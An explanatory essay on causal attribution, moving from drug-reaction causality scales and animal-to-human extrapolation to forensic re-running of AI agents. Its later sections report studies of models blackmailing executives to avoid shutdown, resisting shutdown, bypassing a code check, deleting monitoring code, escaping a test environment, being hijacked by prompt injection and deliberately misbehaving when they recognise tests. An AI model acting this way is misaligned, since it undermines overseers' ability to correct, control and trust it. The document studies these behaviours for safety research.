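A failed rechallenge lowers the probability that the drug caused the reaction to about 50%, but it lowers the Naranjo total by one point. The scale also gives two points if the event followed the drug, as many as for a positive rechallenge. Almost every report describes an event that followed the drug, whether or not the drug caused it, so this timing hardly helps to identify the cause.

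The inputs for the Bayesian method are hard to find. For an old drug and a common side effect, trials may supply the starting odds, but few researchers have measured how often coughs with different causes clear within two weeks. For a new drug, the assessor may have to guess all of them. She can then test whether other reasonable guesses would change the verdict.

A regional drug-safety centre in Porto, Portugal, has used a different kind of Bayesian tool since 2018. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* describes it as a network of linked probabilities that draws on more than 12 years of reports and expert assessments. In one report, a 50-year-old man developed hives on the day he took the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and recovered after stopping it and taking a steroid. The network gave an 83% probability that the expert would grade the case "probable". Because this figure predicts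 the expert's grade rather than whether ciprofloxacin caused the hives, it would be accurate even if the expert were regularly wrong about causes.

The same article reports that the expert agreed with 71% of the network's highest grades, and that every error by the network was one grade too low. These claims cannot both be true, because a highest grade that is wrong can only be too high.

### Assessment by language models

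Drug-safety agencies receive far more reports than experts can study closely, so researchers have begun to test whether language models can grade them. Abate and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 150 reports of inflammation of the heart or its lining after COVID-19 vaccination. GPT-3.5's final classification matched a human expert's in 71% of cases, and Gemini's did in 53%. But GPT-3.5 followed the WHO method's instructions and matched the expert's answers throughout in only 34% of cases, and Gemini in only 7%, so many of the matching classifications came from faulty reasoning.

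Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, tested small models trained on medical texts. The best model agreed with two experts on the Naranjo category in 63% of 150 reports, but on the exact total in only 36 reports. The models did worst on questions about earlier reports of the reaction, timing, other causes and objective evidence, and tended to give confident answers where the experts wrote "unknown". The comparable earlier figure for agreement is 71%, although it comes from different cases and a different method. Heckmann and colleagues say their result almost doubles an earlier 34%, but the 34% measured how well GPT-3.5 followed instructions.

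The same medical model agreed with the experts in only 23% of cases when it used the method that Heckmann and colleagues call WHO-UMC. But the steps they describe are those of the vaccine method, and 140 of the 150 reports concerned other medicines, so the low figure is weak evidence of how well the model could apply the real WHO-UMC categories.

Ha and colleagues tested newer general models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5, on the WHO-UMC scale. The best configuration matched the experts in 80% of assessments, with a kappa of 0.64. A program that always answered "unlikely" would have matched them in 61%, because that was the most common grade. The best model identified 92% of the "certain" cases but only 28% of the "possible" ones, where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. Stronger models released since then may do better.

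All three studies judged the models by their agreement with human assessors, so a model with a perfect score would also reproduce the assessors' mistakes. A better test would resemble the original validation of RUCAM. Researchers could hide the result of a rechallenge, have the model estimate the probability that the drug was responsible, and check whether reactions returned more often when that probability was high. They would need negative rechallenges as well as positive ones, and would have to account for doctors restarting drugs mostly after mild reactions.

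## Carrying a causal finding to a new population

Doctors often treat patients who could not have joined the trials. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials with people aged 18 to 65, but it killed some elderly patients once doctors prescribed it routinely. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that doctors should have suspected this danger, because the liver breaks down benoxaprofen and frail elderly people have weaker livers.

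Extrapolation means inferring that a causal relation found in one population holds in another. Researchers sometimes exclude up to 90% of potentially eligible patients from a trial, and *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* notes that the patients who take part are not usually a random sample. *Randomised trials in context* describes the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's view that a successful trial is good evidence only that the treatment helped some of the participants. The separate claim that it will help people elsewhere needs further evidence.

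Circumstances can also differ. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a programme of extra food, health care and advice for mothers reduced severe malnutrition among children under two by at least a third. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Families often gave the food to others in the household. The programme also advised mothers, but men did the shopping, and in some homes the mother-in-law made the decisions.

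The simplest policy is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a known reason it would not. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, points out the odd consequence that this policy permits extrapolation most freely when people know least about the two populations. The policy is also unreliable, even between species as similar as mice and rats. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992), in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species*, found that a chemical that causes cancer in one rodent species also does so in a second about 75% of the time. If half of all tested chemicals cause cancer in any given species, chance alone would produce a match 50% of the time.

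### Steel's two difficulties and his method

The philosopher Daniel Steel described two difficulties for extrapolation in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. The first, which he calls the extrapolator's circle, is that to know rats are a good guide to a chemical's effects on people, researchers seem to need to know those effects already, which would make the rat study unnecessary. The second is that two populations are never alike in every way that matters, so a method that required perfect similarity would never allow extrapolation.

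Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, which works as follows.

1. Work out the mechanism in the animal, step by step.
2. Identify the steps where animals and people are most likely to differ in a way that would change the outcome.
3. Compare animals and people at those steps only.
4. Where possible, choose a late step that every effect of the cause has to pass through. An earlier difference matters only if it changes what happens there.

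His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by moulds that grow on foods such as peanuts and maize. It causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People who eat contaminated food get more liver cancer, but many of them also have hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers therefore wanted to know whether people respond more like rats or more like mice.

Enzymes in mice, rats and people turn aflatoxin into the same reactive by-product. Mice make it fastest, but they also neutralise it much more effectively than rats or people do. Someone who compared only the first step would have expected mice to be in the most danger. In rats' livers, the by-product attaches to DNA and causes a particular kind of mutation, which researchers also found in human cells grown in a dish. Steel concludes that rats were a better guide to people than mice were. AOP-Wiki, a database of the steps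 by which chemicals cause harm, now includes humans among the species in which aflatoxin causes liver cancer by damaging DNA.

Howick and colleagues reply that Steel has not escaped the circle. Each comparison needed a study of human material, which in their view made the rat studies redundant. They also object that one of the human studies used only blood samples and did not look at patients' health. These criticisms undermine each other. The human studies could show that aflatoxin damages human DNA, but the evidence that this damage leads to tumours came from the rats, because cells in a dish cannot develop liver cancer.

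*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) describes a more serious limitation. The aflatoxin researchers were explaining cancers in people who had already eaten the poison, whereas doctors and governments usually want to predict the effect of something new. Insecticide-treated bed nets, for example, prevent malaria only if people hang them properly, and some people have used them as fishing nets instead. Before anyone hands out nets in a district, no statistics from that district can show how people will use them.

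Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately. Researchers could check whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a free net. Drug companies similarly test drugs on human cells before giving them to patients. Such tests can reveal a step that fails, but they cannot show that all the steps will work together.

### Williamson's wider account

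Williamson builds on Steel's method and connects it to the Russo-Williamson thesis. On his account, researchers first establish the causal claim in a population they can study well. They then establish that the new population has a mechanism similar enough to the one in the original population. Because the mechanisms are similar, the original finding supports a correlation in the new population, even if studies there are too weak to establish one alone. Once researchers have established both the correlation and the mechanism in the new population, they have established the causal claim there.

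Besides tracing the steps of the mechanism, researchers can argue for similarity from evolutionary relationships or from the same result appearing in many species.

Williamson contrasts his account with a view he attributes to evidence-based medicine, that good trials in one population are enough to extend a finding to another if weaker studies in the new population are consistent with them. He rightly considers this too lax, since weak studies are consistent with almost anything. But few people in the field seem to hold this view. Howick and colleagues quote the movement's 1992 statement, which says doctors need to understand the mechanisms of disease to judge whether a trial applies to a patient it would have excluded. The two sides agree more about extrapolation than about what establishes a causal claim in the first place.

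### Four chemicals at IARC

IARC often has to decide whether a chemical that causes cancer in animals also does so in people. The table shows how it classified four such chemicals.

| Chemical | Evidence from animals | Evidence about people | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzo[a]pyrene | Tumours in eight species | The same kind of DNA damage, but no cancer studies of the chemical alone | Carcinogenic |
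| d-Limonene | Kidney tumours in male rats | People lack the protein responsible | Not classifiable (1999) |
| DEHP | Liver tumours in rats and mice | Assessors first thought the mechanism irrelevant to people, then found others that might be relevant | Possibly carcinogenic, not classifiable (2000), possibly carcinogenic (2011) |
| Acrylonitrile | Tumours in rats | Studies of workers gave conflicting results for decades | Probably carcinogenic (1987), possibly carcinogenic (1999), carcinogenic (2024) |

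Benzo[a]pyrene forms when organic material burns incompletely and is present in soot, tobacco smoke and grilled meat. IARC's *Benzo[a]pyrene* (2012) explains that the body turns it into a substance that attaches to DNA. In human cells, this substance attaches to a tumour-suppressing gene at the positions where human lung cancers most often have mutations.

This looks like a counterexample to the Russo-Williamson thesis, because IARC accepted a cause of human cancer without a study that correlated the chemical itself with cancer in people. Wilde and Parkkinen (2017), in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, reply that extrapolation from animals established the correlation. They stress that the evidence came from eight varied species, including mice, monkeys, ducks and newts. A peculiarity of one species might explain its tumours, but peculiarities are unlikely to explain the tumours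 in all eight. Evolution strengthens the argument, because mice are more closely related to people than to newts, so a mechanism that mice and newts both inherited probably goes back to an ancestor of humans too.

The reply is convincing, but benzo[a]pyrene is an easier case than it appears. Coke workers, roofers and smokers all inhale mixtures that contain it, and IARC lists the cancers associated with each exposure. Assessors already knew that such mixtures cause cancer in people, and mainly had to decide whether this ingredient contributes, much as they did with aristolochic acid. Extrapolating to people from animals alone would have been much riskier.

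d-Limonene, which gives orange peel its smell, shows how a difference in mechanism can block an extrapolation. In male rats, it binds to a protein that then builds up in the kidneys and kills cells, and the constant replacement of these cells leads to tumours. Williamson notes that the protein is specific to male rats. Researchers also tested a strain of rats that lacks it, and limonene did not promote kidney tumours in them. This is good evidence that the tumours depend on the protein, though it does not prove that limonene is safe for people.

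In 2000, IARC used similar reasoning to lower its classification of DEHP, a chemical that softens plastics. Its assessors thought that DEHP caused liver tumours in rodents by multiplying peroxisomes, small structures in liver cells, and that this process was not relevant to people. But in 2007, researchers in Japan reported that DEHP also caused liver tumours in mice bred without the receptor that the process depends on. By 2011 the evidence pointed to several other pathways, some of them relevant to people, and IARC raised the classification again.

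A difference between animals and people therefore prevents extrapolation from one to the other only if the chemical causes cancer through no mechanism besides the one found in the animals. An experiment on animals that lacked a crucial component of that mechanism supported this assumption for limonene, but a similar experiment refuted it for DEHP, seven years after IARC had relied on it.

Acrylonitrile is used to make plastics and acrylic fibres. In 1987, IARC had only limited evidence of a correlation in people and of similar mechanisms in people and rats. By 1999, newer studies suggested that smoking explained the earlier excess of cancer among workers, and IARC lowered its classification. Williamson argued in 2019 that the human studies rightly cast doubt on both the correlation and the similarity of mechanisms. The downgrade was reasonable at the time, but in 2024 IARC found sufficient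 evidence that acrylonitrile causes lung cancer in people. The animal results had correctly indicated a hazard, which better studies of people later confirmed.

### When another mechanism hides the effect

Even if people share the mechanism that causes a disease in animals, they may have a second mechanism that cancels its effect. In the early twentieth century, the Russian pathologist Nikolai Anitschkow fed cholesterol to rabbits, and fatty deposits formed in their arteries. He had compelling evidence that the same process occurs in people. But when researchers fed cholesterol to rats and some other animals that are not herbivores, their arteries stayed clear.

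Williamson infers that these animals probably have a counteracting mechanism, and that people might have one too. He concludes that Anitschkow had not established that dietary cholesterol causes the disease in people. Later research supports both Anitschkow's idea and Williamson's caution. Cholesterol in the blood does contribute to clogged arteries, but eating more of it raises blood levels only modestly in most people, partly because the liver then makes less.

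Comparing people with rabbits at each step of the harmful process would not have revealed this. Researchers also had to ask how the human body deals with surplus cholesterol, or feed people different diets and measure their blood cholesterol. Williamson therefore requires all the relevant mechanisms to be similar, including any that counteract the effect. This requirement is right but hard to meet, because researchers cannot compare mechanisms they have not discovered.

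### Objections to relying on mechanisms

Howick and colleagues' first objection is that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete. Nobody expected thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, to cause severe birth defects. Steel advises comparing a late step that every effect must pass through, but this gives no protection if the drug also acts by a route that avoids that step, as the heart rhythm drugs in CAST apparently did.

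Williamson answers that researchers can establish similarity without knowing every detail. This answer works for benzo[a]pyrene, because the results in eight species are evidence of similarity even if no one has traced every step. It works less well for DEHP, where the assessors in 2000 knew a lot about one mechanism but went wrong because they did not know about the others.

Another objection is that researchers usually study mechanisms under tightly controlled laboratory conditions. The herbal remedy St John's wort stimulates enzymes that break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids, but in a clinical study it did not reduce the levels of certain steroid hormones. Williamson replies that every scientific result has to hold outside the conditions that produced it, including results from trials with strict entry rules. That is true, so laboratory findings need the same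 checks as trials. The checks can be fairly quick, since researchers can measure a hormone or a drug in the blood of a few patients within days. St John's wort does lower the levels of some other drugs in patients, including one that prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, so the laboratory finding was a useful warning.

Mechanisms can also have opposite effects in different people. Drugs for epilepsy sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes make depression worse. Williamson says that clinical studies are crucial for detecting such effects, and that only an understanding of the mechanisms can explain them. An explanation found after patients have been harmed comes too late to help their doctor predict the harm, but it can help later doctors if it identifies which patients are at risk.

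The economist and philosopher Francesco Guala argues that extrapolation can succeed even when much of the mechanism is unknown, and he cites a successful case from research on auctions. In laboratory auctions, the winner is often the person who most overestimates the item's value and therefore pays too much. Economists used such experiments to understand how oil companies bid for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, without tracing how each company reached its bid. Guala thinks they could leave large parts of the mechanism unexamined because they had good reasons to believe that it worked similarly in both settings.

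Williamson accepts this example because his account of extrapolation requires only that the mechanisms be similar, however researchers show it. This answers Guala but makes the account less distinctive. If researchers can infer similar mechanisms from similar results, they can meet the requirement without studying mechanisms directly. The Russo-Williamson thesis became less distinctive in the same way when Williamson allowed trials to establish that a mechanism exists. Williamson's account of extrapolation is most informative when results alone do not settle the question, as with limonene, where a specific biological fact changed the conclusion.

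### Reweighting a trial

Statisticians have a different method, which is to adjust a trial's results to fit the new population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat this method as part of a general theory of when causal findings carry over. They complain that researchers usually list what might go wrong with an extrapolation and seldom state the assumptions that would justify it. In the simplest case, their transport formula is

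P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all values of z.

Here do(x) means giving everyone treatment x, y is the outcome, and z is a characteristic such as age group. P refers to the trial population and P\* to the new one. If z is age group, the formula averages the trial results for each age group, weighting each result by that group's share of the new population.

Suppose that a drug helps younger patients more than older ones, and that a clinic has mostly older patients. The figures below are invented.

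| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered on the drug, in the trial | 60% | 45% | 57% |
| Recovered on placebo, in the trial | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Benefit, in percentage points | 20 | 5 | 17 |
| Share of trial patients | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of the clinic's patients | 30% | 70% | 100% |

In the trial, the average benefit is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points. In the clinic, the formula predicts 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points. A doctor who relied on the trial's average would expect almost twice the benefit her patients will get.

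The prediction assumes that the drug has the same effect on people in a given age group in the clinic as in the trial. This is an assumption about mechanisms. In Pearl and Bareinboim's models, each equation represents a mechanism, which they assume stays the same unless somebody intervenes on it.

The assumption could easily fail. Suppose the trial admitted older patients only if their livers were healthy, while half of the clinic's older patients have weak livers. In those patients the drug builds up and reduces recovery by 15 points. The clinic's older patients then lose 5 points on average, and the overall benefit is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5 points, not 9.5. Dividing the patients by liver function would not help, because the trial has no results for people with weak livers. The benoxaprofen trials had the same gap, since they included nobody over 65.

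Adjusting for the wrong characteristic can also create an error. If grey-haired patients benefited less in the trial, this was probably because they were older. A clinic whose patients are the same ages but dye their hair more often should expect the same benefit as the trial, but reweighting by hair colour would overestimate it. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore begin with a causal diagram that marks where the two populations differ, and use it to work out which adjustment, if any, is correct.

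Khosrowi distinguishes three ways populations can differ. They may contain different proportions of each kind of person, the same kind of person may respond more or less strongly, or a step in the mechanism may be missing from one population. Reweighting corrects only for the first. To rule out the other two, researchers need evidence about the mechanism in the new population, so they face Steel's circle again.

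Evidence of a similar mechanism rarely shows how large an effect will be. Wilde and Parkkinen point out that predicting the size of a risk requires much closer similarity than predicting that there is some risk. Animal tests are especially weak evidence of effect size because, as Gold and colleagues note, they use nearly toxic doses, whereas people usually encounter far smaller ones.

The doctor in the example can use both methods. She can use reweighting to estimate roughly what to expect in patients like those in the trial, and her knowledge that the liver breaks down the drug to identify patients who are not like them. Howick and colleagues suggest introducing a treatment slowly in a new population and adjusting it based on the results. She could start patients with weak livers on a low dose and measure the drug in their blood to detect any buildup before it did much harm.

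## Attributing an AI system's action by re-running it with changes

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending emails. If an agent misbehaves and its developer kept the right records, an investigator can look for the cause by putting the agent back in the situation just before the action, changing one thing, and running it a hundred times. Every re-run can start from the same moment. No doctor could do this for Anna and her cough, because stopping and restarting a drug compares her with herself on different days.

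Researchers call this kind of investigation model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers in the field, gives the example of a company that catches its agent deleting the code that monitors the agent. If the agent was only trying to speed up the program, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will probably find a way around the filter. The post calls a harmful action a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead.

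In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors include training, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include an unclear task, a faulty tool, and a prompt injection, which is a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. One incident can involve all three. For example, if nobody has built a filter for emails with hidden instructions, an agent might mistake one of those instructions for a request from its user.

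### What to record

An investigator can test these possibilities only if somebody saved the evidence. The table combines the main recommendations of Ezell and colleagues with the post's advice to keep a copy of the files.

| Record | What it allows the investigator to do |
|---|---|
| System prompt, user's messages and everything the agent read | Recreate what the model had in front of it |
| The model's visible reasoning, replies and actions | Form hypotheses and choose where to make a change |
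| Exact model version and settings, such as the amount of randomness | Run the same system |
| Connecting code and a log of recent changes | Check whether an update caused the problem |
| Tool versions, errors and stored data | Tell a tool fault from a model's error |
| A copy of the files before the action | Restore the agent's workspace |

Companies often delete records of an AI system's inputs and outputs quickly. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept these records for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic normally stores nothing.

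The EchoLeak vulnerability is an example of what outsiders cannot determine without these records. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for its user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

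### Why reading the transcript is not enough

An investigation usually starts with the transcript, the record of what the agent read, wrote and did. Transcripts can be very long. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent driven by OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and each new reading turned up evidence they had missed. Raj and colleagues also found that AI models asked to diagnose failures tend to settle early on a plausible cause.

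Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that even a complete reading of an agent's history cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. One study they cite found that agents often failed to check their work, but that this was also common in successful runs. In their own analysis of a collection of simulated attacks on agents, responses from online services had delivered 84.9% of the successful attacks. This figure reflects how the designers built the collection, since they used that route in 84.6% of the tasks, and does not show that such responses are especially dangerous.

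Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who blames an agent's action on something in its history to support the claim with an executed counterfactual. The investigator restores the agent's situation, changes only the suspected cause, and lets the same agent continue. The change might be to correct an earlier error, or to keep a false statement word for word but attribute it to a different source. In one study they cite, models corrected wrong claims far more often when the claims seemed to come from a user or a tool than when they appeared in the models' own reasoning.

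The word "executed" excludes methods like the one in *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model judges whether a hypothetical repair would have solved the problem. This can quickly identify possible causes in a long transcript. But the judgment is a prediction based on an account of how the failure happened, much like the prediction that suppressing premature heartbeats would save lives.

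### The procedure

*Model Incrimination*, a study of six situations in which agents behaved in worrying ways, recommends forming hypotheses from the model's visible reasoning and testing them by changing the situation. The steps below include the preparation this requires.

1. Preserve the logs, the files and access to the exact model.
2. Re-run the agent without changes, to see whether the action recurs and how often.
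3. Read many of the transcripts, list possible causes, and write down what each one predicts.
4. Change one factor and run the original and changed versions many times.
5. Compare how often the action occurs, and use fresh runs to test any new hypothesis that the results suggest.

The unchanged runs in step 4 do the job of a placebo group. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use them to score how well AI models diagnose failed tasks. A model picks one step in the failed run and proposes a different action, and the agent then continues from there five times. The score is

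effect of the change = success rate after the new action − success rate after repeating the original action.

The best of 13 models proposed changes that raised the success rate by an average of 51 percentage points on 62 failures that agents rarely recovered from by themselves.

As Canale and Soulis acknowledge, a repair can work without identifying the original cause. Suppose an agent sends a customer's data to the wrong person because a database contained an old address. Making the agent confirm the address just before sending would prevent the mistake, even though the fault arose much earlier. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) instead lets the agent choose again at one step and measures how the outcomes shift, but he has so far validated the method only on artificial cases with known causes.

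Investigators also need to check that they have restored the situation correctly, by comparing the restored copies with the original run and not only with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested restoration in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a model so that any difference had to come from the restoration. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 situations tested, but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had not saved the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when tools failed.

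Editing an agent's history does not undo what the agent has already done. If it deleted a file by mistake, the file is still missing after the investigator removes the mistake from the history. To measure the mistake's whole effect, the investigator also has to restore the workspace to its state before the deletion.

### How many re-runs are enough

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same situation can lead to different actions. If an action occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that none of n independent re-runs produces it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 13%, that chance is about 25% for ten re-runs (0.87¹⁰) and about 1.5% for thirty (0.87³⁰).

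| How often the action occurs | Missed by 10 re-runs | Missed by 30 | Missed by 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% of runs | 25% | 1.5% | Almost never |
| 1% of runs | 90% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.1% of runs | 99% | 97% | 74% |

If an agent takes an action in 13% of runs, the action will fail to appear in ten re-runs about one time in four. An investigator who re-runs the agent ten times and sees nothing wrong therefore has little reason to dismiss the original report. She can also mistake an ineffective change for a repair. If she deletes a harmless instruction and the action then fails to appear in ten runs, she may conclude that the instruction was to blame, even though the action could have been absent by chance.

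Measuring a partial effect takes many more runs. She would need about 330 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a change halves the rate from 13% to 6.5%.

Anthropic had trouble detecting a small effect in April 2026, according to InfoQ (2026). Weeks of internal tests had found no problem with an instruction to keep its model's answers short, and Anthropic added it. While later investigating a decline in quality, the company ran a broader set of ablations, which are re-runs with something removed. These showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

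### Blackmail and one instruction

Large effects are much easier to detect. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported tests of 16 models in simulated scenarios where harmful behaviour would serve the model's goals. In the best-known scenario, a model at an invented company learns that it faces shutdown and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs.

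One instruction in such tests told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed it, the rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. By the same reasoning as for Bob and his aspirin, the chance that the instruction was a cause in any one case of blackmail is 68 in 86, or about 79%.

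The post lists this among worrying behaviours with benign explanations, which is too generous. Nobody had told the model to blackmail anyone, and 18% is still a high rate. Anthropic also found that models in its tests acknowledged the ethical objections and went ahead, which is closer to the post's definition of misalignment than to its definition of a mistake.

Investigators can change the model's reasoning instead of its instructions. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four other models. They removed one sentence at a time and let the model continue 100 times from that point. Models often repeat a deleted idea later, so the researchers also looked at runs in which the idea never returned. Removing statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the outcome, while removing statements that formed a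 plan had a larger effect.

This is good evidence against treating a model's stated reason as its real one, but weaker evidence that the threat of shutdown played no part. A cause can affect a model's reasoning without appearing in it. Macar and colleagues found that a hint about the answer gradually pushed a model towards that answer, even when the hint never appeared in its reasoning. Removing the threat from the scenario would test its role more directly.

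### Several causes at once

Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause when another is sufficient by itself, as with the two drugs that each cure the same infection. The researchers Aditya and Gerson found an example when they asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email, which the researchers counted as whistleblowing.

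| Change to the situation | Rate of whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Replace the surveillance with ordinary business content | 0% |
| Remove the ethically troubling content | 35% |
| State that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Move the client from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Remove several motives together | 19% |
| Remove the same motives and move the client to Sweden | 3% |

Moving the client to Sweden lowered the rate by only 6 percentage points while the other motives were present, a difference that chance could explain. After those motives were removed, the same change lowered the rate by 16 points. An investigator who tested each factor separately would have concluded that the country hardly mattered.

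When the model had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors more often (in every run) than ethical concerns (in 84% of runs), although removing the ethical content had by far the larger effect.

Another model, DeepSeek v3.2, never blew the whistle in the same situation. This suggests that the behaviour depends partly on how developers built or trained the model, but it does not show which part of the training matters. Finding that out by the same method would require retraining the model with one thing changed, which is usually far too expensive.

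In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to post offensive messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update had accidentally brought back old instructions. xAI used ablations to find the lines responsible, and Willison (2025) quotes the three it identified. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reply "just like a human". The second might well be harmless alone, so investigators in such a case should also test the lines in combination.

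### Resistance to shutdown

The research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their machine would shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found a simpler explanation, which *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises. The models had to finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and nobody had told them which mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed at once in 84% of 1,000 runs when it was told in advance to allow the shutdown, and in all 1,000 runs when it was told that this took priority over everything else. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate of resistance under the clearer wording could still be as high as 0.3%.

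Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* found that clearer instructions reduced shutdown resistance but did not eliminate it in all cases. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) later ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

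The successful repair also does not fully settle the model's motive. Aspirin can relieve a headache that was not caused by a lack of aspirin. Similarly, a clear instruction may have overridden a tendency to prevent shutdown, so its success does not show that the tendency was absent. In another experiment, Gemini complied every time when the request to shut down came only after it had finished the problems. This is evidence against a general drive to survive, but it is consistent with resisting shutdown in order to finish a task, which could also be dangerous if the task were important enough.

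### The coding agent that avoided a check

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also describes an investigation designed to distinguish between possible motives. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a codebase and then save a small file. The code already contained many errors, so the check blocked the file until somebody fixed them. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions. Its reasoning often included remarks about how much work fixing the errors would take.

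Laziness, misunderstanding and deliberate deception could all produce this behaviour, so the researchers worked out what else each would predict.

| Possible motive | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids effort | It gets around the check less often when there are fewer errors | The rate fell smoothly as errors decreased |
| It thinks it should not fix the errors | Asked about the situation from the outside, it sometimes advises leaving them | It never did |
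| It knows that the user would object and hides what it did | After getting around the check, it more often picks a narrow review that would miss this | It did not |

The researchers concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence of misalignment. The second result makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely. The first result is less decisive. Fewer errors also make success more likely, so the model may have avoided the check because it doubted that it could fix everything. Comparing many trivial errors with a few difficult ones would help separate laziness from doubt.

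The researchers doubt the third result. The model might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice of reviews. It might also knowingly cut corners but be unwilling to hide it. The test would be more informative if the researchers had shown that it detects a model known to be deceptive, just as a laboratory checks a blood test on patients known to have the disease.

### Services that change and models that notice

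Some incidents are impossible to recreate fully, for example because a website the agent used has since changed or a company has withdrawn the model. The post suggests that a language model could imitate the missing service. That may be good enough if the service played a minor part, but an imitation could easily leave out the detail that triggered the action.

An imitation may also look artificial, and models sometimes behave better or worse when they recognise a test. A model might behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, but the post also cites work by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models recognised which bad action a test was designed to detect and took it on purpose.

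Aditya and Gerson checked for signs that the model recognised the whistleblowing case as a test. The model mentioned a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it behaved almost identically in those runs and the rest. This is reassuring, but the check cannot detect a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

If both versions of a situation look equally artificial, comparing them can still show that an instruction affects the model's behaviour in that situation. The effect may not be the same in real use, but starting from the records of a real incident instead of an invented one gives better evidence of whether it is. The investigator should also check that her change has not made the test more obvious. If removing an instruction makes a scenario less believable, the behaviour may stop because the model is responding to signs of a test rather than to the missing instruction.

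## Whether an AI incident finding should also need evidence from inside the model

Investigators can re-run an agent to learn which changes to its situation change its behaviour, but not what happens inside the model to produce those changes. A developer can record every number a model computes, whereas a doctor can measure very little of what goes on in a patient's cells. Supporters of the Russo-Williamson thesis might therefore expect investigators to look inside the model before calling the cause of an incident established. Whether that is reasonable depends on what investigators can learn with the tools for looking inside.

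### Reading activations and changing them

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer of the network, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and what they do.

Researchers have several tools for reading activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks a list of activations into a few active "features" from a large dictionary, and researchers label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.

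All these readings are correlational. Suppose a feature labelled "being tested" is active whenever an agent behaves well. The agent may behave well because it represents the situation as a test. But the wording of the task might instead activate the feature and separately lead the agent to behave well, in which case the feature would have no influence on the behaviour.

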